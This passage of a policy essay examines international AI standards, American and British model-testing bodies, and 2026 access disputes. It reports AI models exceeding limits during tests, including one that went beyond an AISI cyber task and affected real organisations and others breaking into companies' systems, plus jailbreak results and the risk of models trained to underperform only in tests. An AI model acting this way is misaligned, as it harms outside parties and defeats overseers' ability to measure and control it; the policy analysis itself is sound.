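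IFP doesn't propose an equal partnership, though. It also wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which it thinks could help extend the American lead over China from about eight months to more than two years. A longer lead would give Washington more time and leverage in the talks. Chinese negotiators might reasonably wonder why they should help a government write guidelines while it works to widen its lead over them.

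### Aviation, atomic energy and climate science

Gizmodo reported that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for an international AI watchdog. People who want a neutral body for AI usually base their proposals on an existing organization in another field.

| Body | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Adopt minimum safety standards and audit how governments apply them | Ground an airline, or force a standard on a government that formally declares a difference from it |
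| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Inspect nuclear sites under binding agreements and report violations to the Security Council | Enter a country that throws its inspectors out |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Review published research and have governments approve a summary line by line | Run its own experiments, or require any government to act |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has more influence than its formal powers would give it, because a country can turn away aircraft whose certificates fall below the ICAO minimum, and few airlines can afford to lose that business. Governments could likewise refuse to admit an AI model without an accepted test result. This would not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

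The IAEA is a closer comparison for that kind of model, because its inspectors visit facilities and check records. But its rules are lightest for the states that most need watching. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer. Under similar rules, an AI agency could fully inspect every country except those with frontier developers. Uranium is also easier to inspect than AI, because inspectors can weigh it. And when North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002, the agency could report it but couldn't make the country let them back in.

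Governments would probably find a panel like the IPCC the easiest option to accept, because it needs no access to secret models and threatens nobody. The United Nations has already set up a scientific panel on AI. Such a panel could settle arguments about which tests measure something real. But the IPCC takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, even longer than ISO takes to develop a standard.

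### What a neutral body would lack

Supporters of an American lead reply that a neutral body would have no models to test, no classified knowledge and no speed.

They are largely right about access. According to Nguyen and colleagues, outside testers see a model at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. The US government can restrict access further. In September the White House sought an American review before Britain's institute could test new models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Earlier in the summer, Nolan writes, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. A government that can do this could presumably also stop a company from sending an unreleased model to a laboratory in Geneva. Even if a neutral body with equal votes outvoted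 the United States nine to one, the United States could still decide who saw the model.

Classified knowledge is a similar problem. An executive order of June 2026 was to keep some of the benchmarks in the American testing framework confidential, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026). Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving detailed findings to the developer and keeping only the most dangerous details classified. Foreign governments could then use the ratings without seeing the classified details. But Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a body with early access to every frontier model would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. Staff from dozens of countries would make it harder to protect.

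The argument about speed is easier to judge with some numbers. Suppose an American standard takes 6 months to write and five of ten countries adopt it. A Network standard takes 12 months and eight adopt it, and a fully neutral one takes 30 months and all ten adopt it. Multiplying the number of countries by the months in which they use the standard gives a rough measure of coverage. (The figures are invented, and they count every country equally.)

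| Time since work began | American | Network | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 60 | 48 | 0 |
| 24 months | 90 | 96 | 0 |
| 60 months | 270 | 384 | 300 |

The Network standard overtakes the American one after 22 months, and the neutral standard does so after 54. The better choice therefore depends on how long a standard stays useful. If models outgrow a test in 18 months, a fast leader is better even if half the countries stay away. Shared leadership is better suited to rules that stay useful longer, such as how to report uncertainty or what counts as an incident.

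The reply shows that a neutral body can't do much about American models without Washington's cooperation, but not that Washington has to write the standard. A committee can design a good test without access to unreleased models and leave the testing to national institutes that have it.

### The case against any common standard

President Trump has put the opposite case most bluntly. On 14 September 2026 he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI (Boak, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*). Eight days later he told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, 2026, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*). His wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping,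 according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026).

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave a fuller version of this argument at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world left unused for decades out of fear. Rules made in the name of safety can prevent large benefits without anyone noticing, because those benefits never appear. He also argued that AI governance "must be local", since people in different countries need different things (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He thinks that central control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely.

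Trump's alternative is to have the Justice Department watch AI. Courts can punish harm after it happens, so nobody has to predict it with a laboratory test. This is a sensible way to deal with a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, but it is much less reassuring for an engineered virus, because punishing someone afterwards would not undo the harm.

How much American officials have ruled out is less clear than their speeches suggest. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects all efforts to assert "centralized control in global governance of AI". The transcript and the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General* both use this wording, but Axios (2025) quoted him as saying "centralized control and global governance". With "in", he objected only to central control, whereas "and" would mean he objected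 to global governance of any sort. In New Delhi he removed the doubt by saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

Even this broader version doesn't obviously cover a voluntary test method. A laboratory that counts successes the way the Network recommends has not handed control to anyone, and a government can stop using the method whenever it likes. The worry is more reasonable if the method is a first step toward an enforced limit, which supporters of a common standard often hope for. Once dozens of governments use the same test, they can more easily agree on a limit and then enforce it.

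### Large firms and open-weight developers

Kratsios also said that a focus on safety and speculative risks "entrenches incumbents" and leaves developing countries out. Vice President JD Vance voiced a related suspicion, saying that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them that it felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse".

Suppose that preparing a model for an official test costs $10 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. The smaller company would have to consider whether to stay in business.

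Developers of open-weight models also worry about what happens if they fail a test. The developer of a closed model can add filters and try again, but users can remove the filters from an open-weight model, so its developer may have to either weaken the model or not release it. Enough people suspect frontier companies would welcome this result that Anthropic has publicly stated it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, as Willison noted.

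Lehane, who would limit the rules to the leading laboratories, replies that such rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name". He points out that most open models compete on cost and control, not at the frontier.

That answer is good today but may not last. IFP thinks developers may be improving the efficiency of training at least tenfold a year. At exactly that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train now would cost $10 million in two years. Lehane himself expects open models to approach today's frontier. By then, a threshold fixed at today's level of danger would cover small developers. A threshold that rose with the frontier would exempt them, but it would also exempt models as capable as those that alarmed governments in 2026. The rising threshold could still make sense if defenses had improved enough in those two years. IFP considers this possible for software, where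 defenders can find and patch flaws early, but much harder for biology.

### Standards that come too early

Another objection is that a standard may lock in a poor measure if nobody yet knows how to measure dangerous capabilities well. Nguyen and colleagues, who want a standards body, concede that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks become too easy as models improve, testers fail to report uncertainty, and a developer may change a system the week after it is certified.

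Suppose governments had agreed in April 2026 to treat one full takeover of The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network, as the sign that a model is dangerous. Mythos Preview would have met that threshold immediately, and most frontier models would probably have done so before long. Governments would then have needed a new agreement. Every developer would have had a reason to study that one network, and any law that cited the test would have kept citing it. Until the science improves, it may be better to let several institutes try different tests and see which ones predict real harm.

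Nguyen and colleagues would address this by certifying how a company tests and monitors its models rather than a particular score. They would label early results as provisional and require the standards body to keep revising its methods. This approach would stay useful for longer, but governments would learn less from it. A company can follow an excellent testing process and find that its model is extremely dangerous, and a certificate for the process doesn't specify what should happen next.

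Waiting also has a drawback, because other governments are already writing rules. Lehane lists state laws and bills that OpenAI has supported, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. He hopes that states will converge on similar safeguards, which Congress can later adopt. Congress could override state laws, but not the European Union's binding rules. Without a common standard, developers would therefore face several standards, including some on which the United States has no vote.

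This reply is strong against anyone who hopes that refusing a standard will keep companies free of rules. It is weaker against the worry about poor measures, because comparing several different tests can reveal their errors.

### Whether Washington wants the job

The US government, which OpenAI wants as leader, has made many of these arguments against a common standard. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the administration again rejected a global framework, and Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, urged countries to view AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. In New Delhi, Kratsios said the United States wanted to work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards".

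Yet the administration is also involved in setting standards. In the same speech, Kratsios announced an initiative for industry-led standards on AI agents. Brookings notes that the United States then signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, along with China, the EU and the rest of the G7, after staying out of the statement from the previous summit in Paris. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July the administration was negotiating voluntary standards with developers for the release of advanced models. These actions are consistent if the administration objects to rules that bind it from outside but likes American standards that other countries choose to use. If so, it might well lead on test methods but refuse to negotiate thresholds.

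The United States has preferred to leave much of the work at home to the companies. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of several large AI firms signed an accord under which each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a committee of its board review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He promised the same day never to "stifle" the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, concluded that the country would stick to self-regulation. Auditors hired by separate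 companies could easily check different things, which a common standard is meant to prevent.

The administration has still intervened in model releases. Besides the suspension of Anthropic's models, officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Nolan describes a policy with few rules and little transparency, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that safety reviews are inconsistent. A published standard would help with that, but it would also give officials less freedom, because it is harder to hold back one company's model and allow another's with the same score if everyone can see the test and the limit.

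Allies have to judge whether a leader with these habits would stay with a standard it had persuaded them to adopt. If they doubt it enough, refusing is the better choice, as in the game with two standards. Washington could reduce the doubt fairly easily by publishing the testing framework it completed in August. It had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

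## How strong and independent American testing is

A foreign government asked to adopt a standard drafted by CAISI would want to know whether CAISI's tests are good and whether CAISI can report a bad result about an American model. The evidence on the quality of the tests is fairly encouraging, but the evidence on CAISI's ability to report a bad result is poor, mostly because of events in 2026.

### From safety institute to CAISI

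CAISI grew out of an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Jake Taylor, who helped set it up at NIST, recalls in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that more than 200 organisations joined its consortium at the start and worked out norms on subjects such as child safety and biodefence. He thinks the founders' one big mistake was not having testers work inside the laboratories, beside the people building the models. The testers had neither the money nor the access to do so.

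In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier companies. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute and its agreements remained in place. MeriTalk reports that CAISI later renegotiated the agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities.

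Few testers anywhere have access as good as CAISI's. In May 2026 it signed agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements also allow tests after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by NIST's count, including some of unreleased models. Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* adds that developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed.

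CAISI has little money to use it with. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan that a federal technology fund spread over two years. A third of the budget is therefore borrowed. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. (A 2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put CAISI's budget at a tenth of AISI's. But the memo's own figures set a yearly sum for CAISI beside an initial sum for AISI, so Transformer's ratio is probably the better guide.)

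CAISI seems to have good staff. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI. But the documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, and companies can't publish classified ones, so this is weaker evidence that CAISI finds less than it looks. Either way, foreign governments can read about AISI's discoveries but have to guess at CAISI's.

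CAISI also has no legal powers. No law requires developers to submit models to it, and no official or company has to act on its findings.

CAISI's position inside the government is even weaker. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. In May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements and did not explain why. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

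Officials who control which test results are published can mislead readers even if every test is conducted honestly. Suppose CAISI tests 100 American models and finds serious problems in 20, and officials release all 80 good reports but only 10 of the bad ones. Readers would put the rate of serious problems at 11% (10 of 90), when the true rate is 20%. A sceptical ally could check all 90 reports, find no mistakes, and still underestimate the rate. These numbers are invented, and there is no evidence that officials have selected reports in this way.

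### The DeepSeek evaluation

In the autumn of 2025 CAISI published a long evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, according to GovConExec. Two press summaries, BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* and Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, give more of the results:

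- The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model, with the widest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity.
- Agents running on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the simulation they sent phishing messages and ran malware.
- When testers used a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests. The American models complied with 8%.
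- DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often.
- One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less on average.

The gap in the jailbreak results is too large to be sampling error. Even if CAISI had tried only 100 requests on each side, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 87% to 97% for DeepSeek and from 4% to 15% for the American models. A false gap of that size would require a real difference in how the testers treated the two sides, such as leaving filters on for one and off for the other.

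A tester can score every model fairly and still choose questions that favour one side. CAISI, for example, measured how often models repeat the Chinese government's claims. A laboratory in Beijing could just as easily test for Washington's claims, and American models would probably do worse. The cost result is similarly limited, because it covers only one of four American models and doesn't show that American models are cheaper in general. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also lists "adoption" among the areas where DeepSeek lagged, but adoption reflects market share and has little to do with safety or capability.

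Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick drew a broader conclusion from the evaluation than its results supported. According to GovConExec, he said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but CAISI had tested one Chinese company. The results don't show whether it is dangerous to rely on Mistral, which is French, and a French official reading Lutnick's remark might wonder what CAISI would conclude about Mistral if asked.

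A body instructed to promote American interests can probably still be an impartial tester when others can repeat its work. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run the published benchmarks on them, so CAISI would have risked exposure by inventing a result. But when an American developer keeps its model's weights private, a foreign government can repeat the test only if the company, and perhaps Washington, allows it. CAISI's evaluations are therefore hardest to verify for the American models that matter most to an international standard. Joint tests would help, and NIST lists at least one joint exercise between CAISI and AISI.

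### Executive Order 14409

While CAISI was signing its agreements in May, the White House was writing an executive order on the same subject. In the draft, it asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would delay their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and the final text reduced the limit to 30 days. Trump cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked what he read. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he would do nothing to endanger that lead, according to Fortune (2026). He signed the order on 2 June without a ceremony.

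The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of what is now Executive Order 14409. Its testing section works like this:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and settle the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a given model has reached it.
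3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using this section to create a licensing system.

The order calls for a threshold, which the members of the Network have not managed to agree on. It keeps that threshold secret, so other governments cannot adopt it, dispute it or know how strict it is. The order covers only cyber capabilities, leaving out biological and chemical weapons, two of the three risks that CAISI is supposed to focus on. It never mentions CAISI, and it involves the Commerce Department only through the director of NIST, one of the officials that the lead agencies consult.

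Giving the decision to the NSA makes some sense, since it knows more about breaking into computers than almost anyone. But the NSA also spies on foreign governments, and they may not want it judging AI models on their behalf. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) also objects that the NSA director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it. If the benchmark contains a mistake, nobody outside the agency can notice it.

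### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government restricted two leading models by a different route. Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to provide Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any "foreign person" anywhere, including foreigners on its own staff. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone, and public access to Fable 5 did not return until 30 June.

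Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, reconstructs the 24 hours before the letter. Security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way to jailbreak the models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. It is unclear whether any third party checked the claim, and Anthropic said the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The legal basis was also doubtful, because the government relied on export-control law, but the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

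CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier. Its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he later held technical meetings with Anthropic. But Transformer found little sign that the evaluations affected the outcome, which it attributes to "a war of influence" among people close to the president, including Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles and former AI adviser David Sacks.

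This does not show that CAISI's tests were bad. A jailbreak is a failure of safeguards, and even an accurate capability score does not help predict one. Officials who learned of a serious jailbreak on a Thursday might reasonably have wanted to act the next day. But the government lacked a way to have CAISI check Amazon's claim, decide how serious it was and choose a milder response than a worldwide shutdown.

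It also lacked a way to show that it was treating companies alike. In *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, Mike Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and asks whether a phone call about a GPT-5.5 jailbreak would have led to the same order. He adds that when the administration lifted the restrictions, it did not explain what had changed to make Anthropic's model safe. The government had already quarrelled with Anthropic in March, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it asked for limits on military use of its models. Rasser's case for reform doesn't depend on whether the June order was retaliation. He is right to leave that question open, because nobody has published the evidence that would settle it.

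The letter's wording matters to other countries as much as the process behind it, because the letter restricted foreigners' access to the models. Americans lost access too only because Anthropic saw no other way to comply. A company or hospital in Seoul that depended on Fable 5 lost it because of a finding that the Korean government could not examine.

### The August framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to turn its testing section into a working framework. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that a White House official said they had met the deadline. Companies went to the White House that day to review the text. Forlini (2026) called it the current draft in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, and she was unsure whether it was final.

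The administration decided not to publish the framework, so what outsiders know comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) collects several. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are "state of the art" and pose a "national-security risk", but someone familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define either term. Companies are to hand over models that are nearly ready for launch. A mixture of officials, rather than a single agency, runs the review. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, where even the developer's employees may have limited access.

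That last provision could prove the most useful, because it would limit a company's own use of an unreleased model, though only for the last 30 days.

Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This spares small American developers a review, although some fear that customers will prefer products with government approval. It also exempts the Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most. An international standard with the same exemption would not cover open-weight models from China's leading open developers.

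People on both sides of the debate over federal AI rules objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, complained that a rulebook doesn't work "if only tech companies know what's in" it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who wants lighter rules, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

### The companies' own auditors

The accord of 29 September, officially the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, moved much of the checking back to the companies. Duball lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not on the list. Meta and Nvidia signed, though neither was among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had described in May. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start".

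A few days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry (2026), *Trump unveils AI task force*). On 3 December the force met the six signatories and set the accord's first deadlines. By the end of December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

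The White House published these commitments in a statement on X (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). This is sensible to monitor after a summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other companies' systems during tests. But it concerns how a company supervises its models, while a capability evaluation measures what they could do. The commitments remain voluntary, and they don't give the six auditors a common test to run or a deadline for finishing.

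Stan names several officials who attended the meeting, including the vice chair, Emil Michael, but not CAISI's director. Rasser recounts that Michael, a Pentagon official, publicly called Anthropic's chief executive "a liar" during their dispute. Michael may well treat the company fairly, but an official with that history would not normally supervise it in a testing system that others are supposed to trust.

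### Proposals for repair

Almost every plan to fix this calls for giving CAISI more money. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million for CAISI, slightly more than AISI's current funding. The draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Every frontier company would need a licensed auditor but could ignore the auditor's advice. The draft has almost no chance of passing in this Congress because most Democrats disliked a provision overriding state laws.

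Smaller bills would enact parts of it. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI into law and raise its budget to $20 million, the most that a House spending ceiling allows. Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish, but by itself it would not have kept Burns in his job or the June reports public. For that, Congress would need to give the director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish.

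The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would let the government act on auditors' findings. An auditor who finds an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton points out that neither this bill nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before release, whether the public should get the model at all. He would require that decision for every frontier model and bar the sale of any that failed.

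In a 2025 memo, the Federation proposed expanding CAISI into a "CAISI+", whose director could warn the president directly. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Much of the money would buy secure computing, because some tests need a complete copy of the model, and losing that copy to a foreign spy would do more harm than the testing did good. The memo cites an estimate that CAISI+ would need 128 to 512 advanced chips, compared with 200,000 in one company's training cluster. In an October 2026 paper, the Federation proposed a cheaper fix for the executive order, in which federally funded research centres would assess models against the classified benchmark and NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

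Taylor wants CAISI to publish one tier of its tests and run it alongside the classified process. Federal agencies could then ask AI vendors for evidence from the public tests. He would also fund the teams inside laboratories that the founders left out in 2023.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Private auditors with a licence | The company may ignore the advice |
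| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors with a licence | The Commerce Secretary may suspend the model |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed auditors | The developer may not release the model |
| CAISI+ | A larger CAISI | The director can warn the president |
| Federation's October paper | Federally funded research centres | Federal agencies make the final decision, as now |
| Taylor's public tier | CAISI, partly from inside the laboratories | Federal buyers see the evidence |

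Under these plans, testers who are more independent of the companies tend to be less independent of the White House. Private auditors would be further from politics, but the companies they audit would pay them, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. The research centres take no money from developers, but they work for the Defense Department, which wouldn't reassure a foreign government worried about Washington. CAISI would be the simplest choice and the easiest for a president to pressure. Sexton concedes that a future administration could use the power to block releases for reasons other than safety. OpenAI's blueprint gives CAISI no such power, but the June episode suggests that this offers little protection, since the government blocked two models anyway.

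Rasser wants Congress to create a separate review agency with its own emergency powers, protection against capture and a path to mutual recognition with allies. This proposal fits the events of June best, because the agency could have tested Amazon's claim and ordered a measure short of a shutdown. It would also take the longest to set up.

### What has to stay secret

There are three reasons to classify a benchmark. A developer who sees the questions can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures memory. If the developer knows the threshold, it can aim for a score just below it. A realistic test of whether a model can attack a power station might also give people fairly good guidance on how to attack one.

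Taylor replies that cryptography settled this argument decades ago. The algorithms that protect federal systems are public, NIST chose the latest generation in the open, and people trust them for that reason. But the comparison is imperfect. A good cipher stays safe when an attacker knows how it works, because only the key has to be secret. The questions in a capability evaluation are like that key, so publishing all of them would ruin the test.

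What the comparison does support is publishing everything else: how the testers ran the model, how they counted a success, how uncertain they were, and what score would worry them. Publishing some of the questions can even make cheating easier to spot. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions of similar difficulty, of which CAISI publishes 200 at random. An honest model should score about the same on both parts, say 60%. With these numbers the gap between the two scores would usually stay within 8 percentage points by chance. A model that scored 85% on the public questions and 60% on the secret ones would give its developer some explaining to do. (The check is much weaker for long tasks like The Last Ones, because no tester has a thousand of those.)

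Whether to publish the threshold is a harder decision. A public threshold gives developers a reason to keep models just below it, which may be fine if they actually make the model less capable, but very harmful if they train it to do worse only in tests. If the threshold is secret, however, other governments can't compare it with their own. If the NSA told Japan's institute that a model was not a "covered frontier model", the institute would know that the model had fallen below some threshold, but not whether Japan would have set a similar one.

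CAISI could earn some trust at little risk by releasing old tests along with the scores it gave at the time. Once every leading model scores close to 100% on a cyber benchmark and defenders have patched the flaws it uses, the questions have lost most of their value to both testers and attackers. Testers in Tokyo or Paris could rerun the released tests on the open-weight models CAISI had scored and check its results.

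## How Britain and other middle powers respond

No ally has yet had to accept or refuse an American standard for capability tests, so the best guide to how allies would respond is what they have done so far. Britain's record is the most useful because its institute has worked closely with American testers and companies. Middle powers in AI have money and expertise but little control over the leading developers. They include Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and, for now, India, despite its size.

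### What AISI can do

AISI began in 2023 with £100 million and now has several times CAISI's funding and staff. It is a research organisation inside the British science department, and it can test unreleased models only when developers let it.

By the summer of 2026, that access was deep. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards on Anthropic's general-release models. AISI asked the model to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network and deliberately left it connected to the internet. In 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

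AISI published a report on the incident on 4 August, and its cyber tests no longer have internet access by default. Foreign governments should find this fairly reassuring, since AISI told the public about a failure that its own set-up had made possible. Two months earlier, CAISI had lost the freedom to publish its assessments. But a cautious American official could conclude from the same report that foreign testers should have to wait for access to models.

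### Joint tests and later promises

Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to consider exchanging staff. That autumn their institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release, and then OpenAI's o1. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. They also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards, which the American testers got around in most cases.

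The tests were joint only in a limited sense. Each institute ran its own tests, compared the new model with older ones, and shared its findings with the other institute and the developer. Neither government skipped a test because the other had done it. The exercise is therefore good evidence that the two institutes can work side by side on an unreleased model, but it provides almost no evidence that either country would rely on the other's results.

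Later promises were broader and less firm. In a technology deal of September 2025, the two governments said that CAISI and AISI would exchange staff and work together on measurement and standards. Washington paused the deal three months later in a trade dispute. In September 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced another agreement, an "AI defence partnership" to protect critical infrastructure, but *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) notes that his speech gave no further detail.

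### The access dispute of autumn 2026

By then Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from AISI. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the company had never before left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that it was working with the US government to add partners at home and abroad. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that the US government alone would review frontier models from then on.

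The fears soon looked reasonable. On 22 September Burnham met Trump at the United Nations and announced the defence partnership. That day Anthropic also launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan.

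The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is a serious reason, because a model that finds software flaws will find them in American government computers too, and officials who see it first can start patching. But the reason is weaker for models the companies had already launched. Once customers can use a model, keeping it from Britain's AISI does little for American security, unless AISI would have received a version with fewer safeguards.

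A senior official also told Politico that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, so the claim can be true only if American agencies normally went first and left some time for the British. Even a policy about the order of testing can shut out a foreign tester without anyone formally refusing it. If American agencies use all 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for and the company launches the next day, AISI has no time to test.

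Anthropic appears to have complied. It declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Both had reasons to avoid a dispute with the White House, even if they valued British testing. In June the government had made Anthropic withdraw two models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the government was dictating which companies could use new models from either developer. OpenAI limited a release in June even though Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

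The British government lobbied privately through its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays a report that AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI had lost access to DeepMind's models even though the company, which has an American parent, is headquartered in London. This suggests that hosting a laboratory does not guarantee access to its models.

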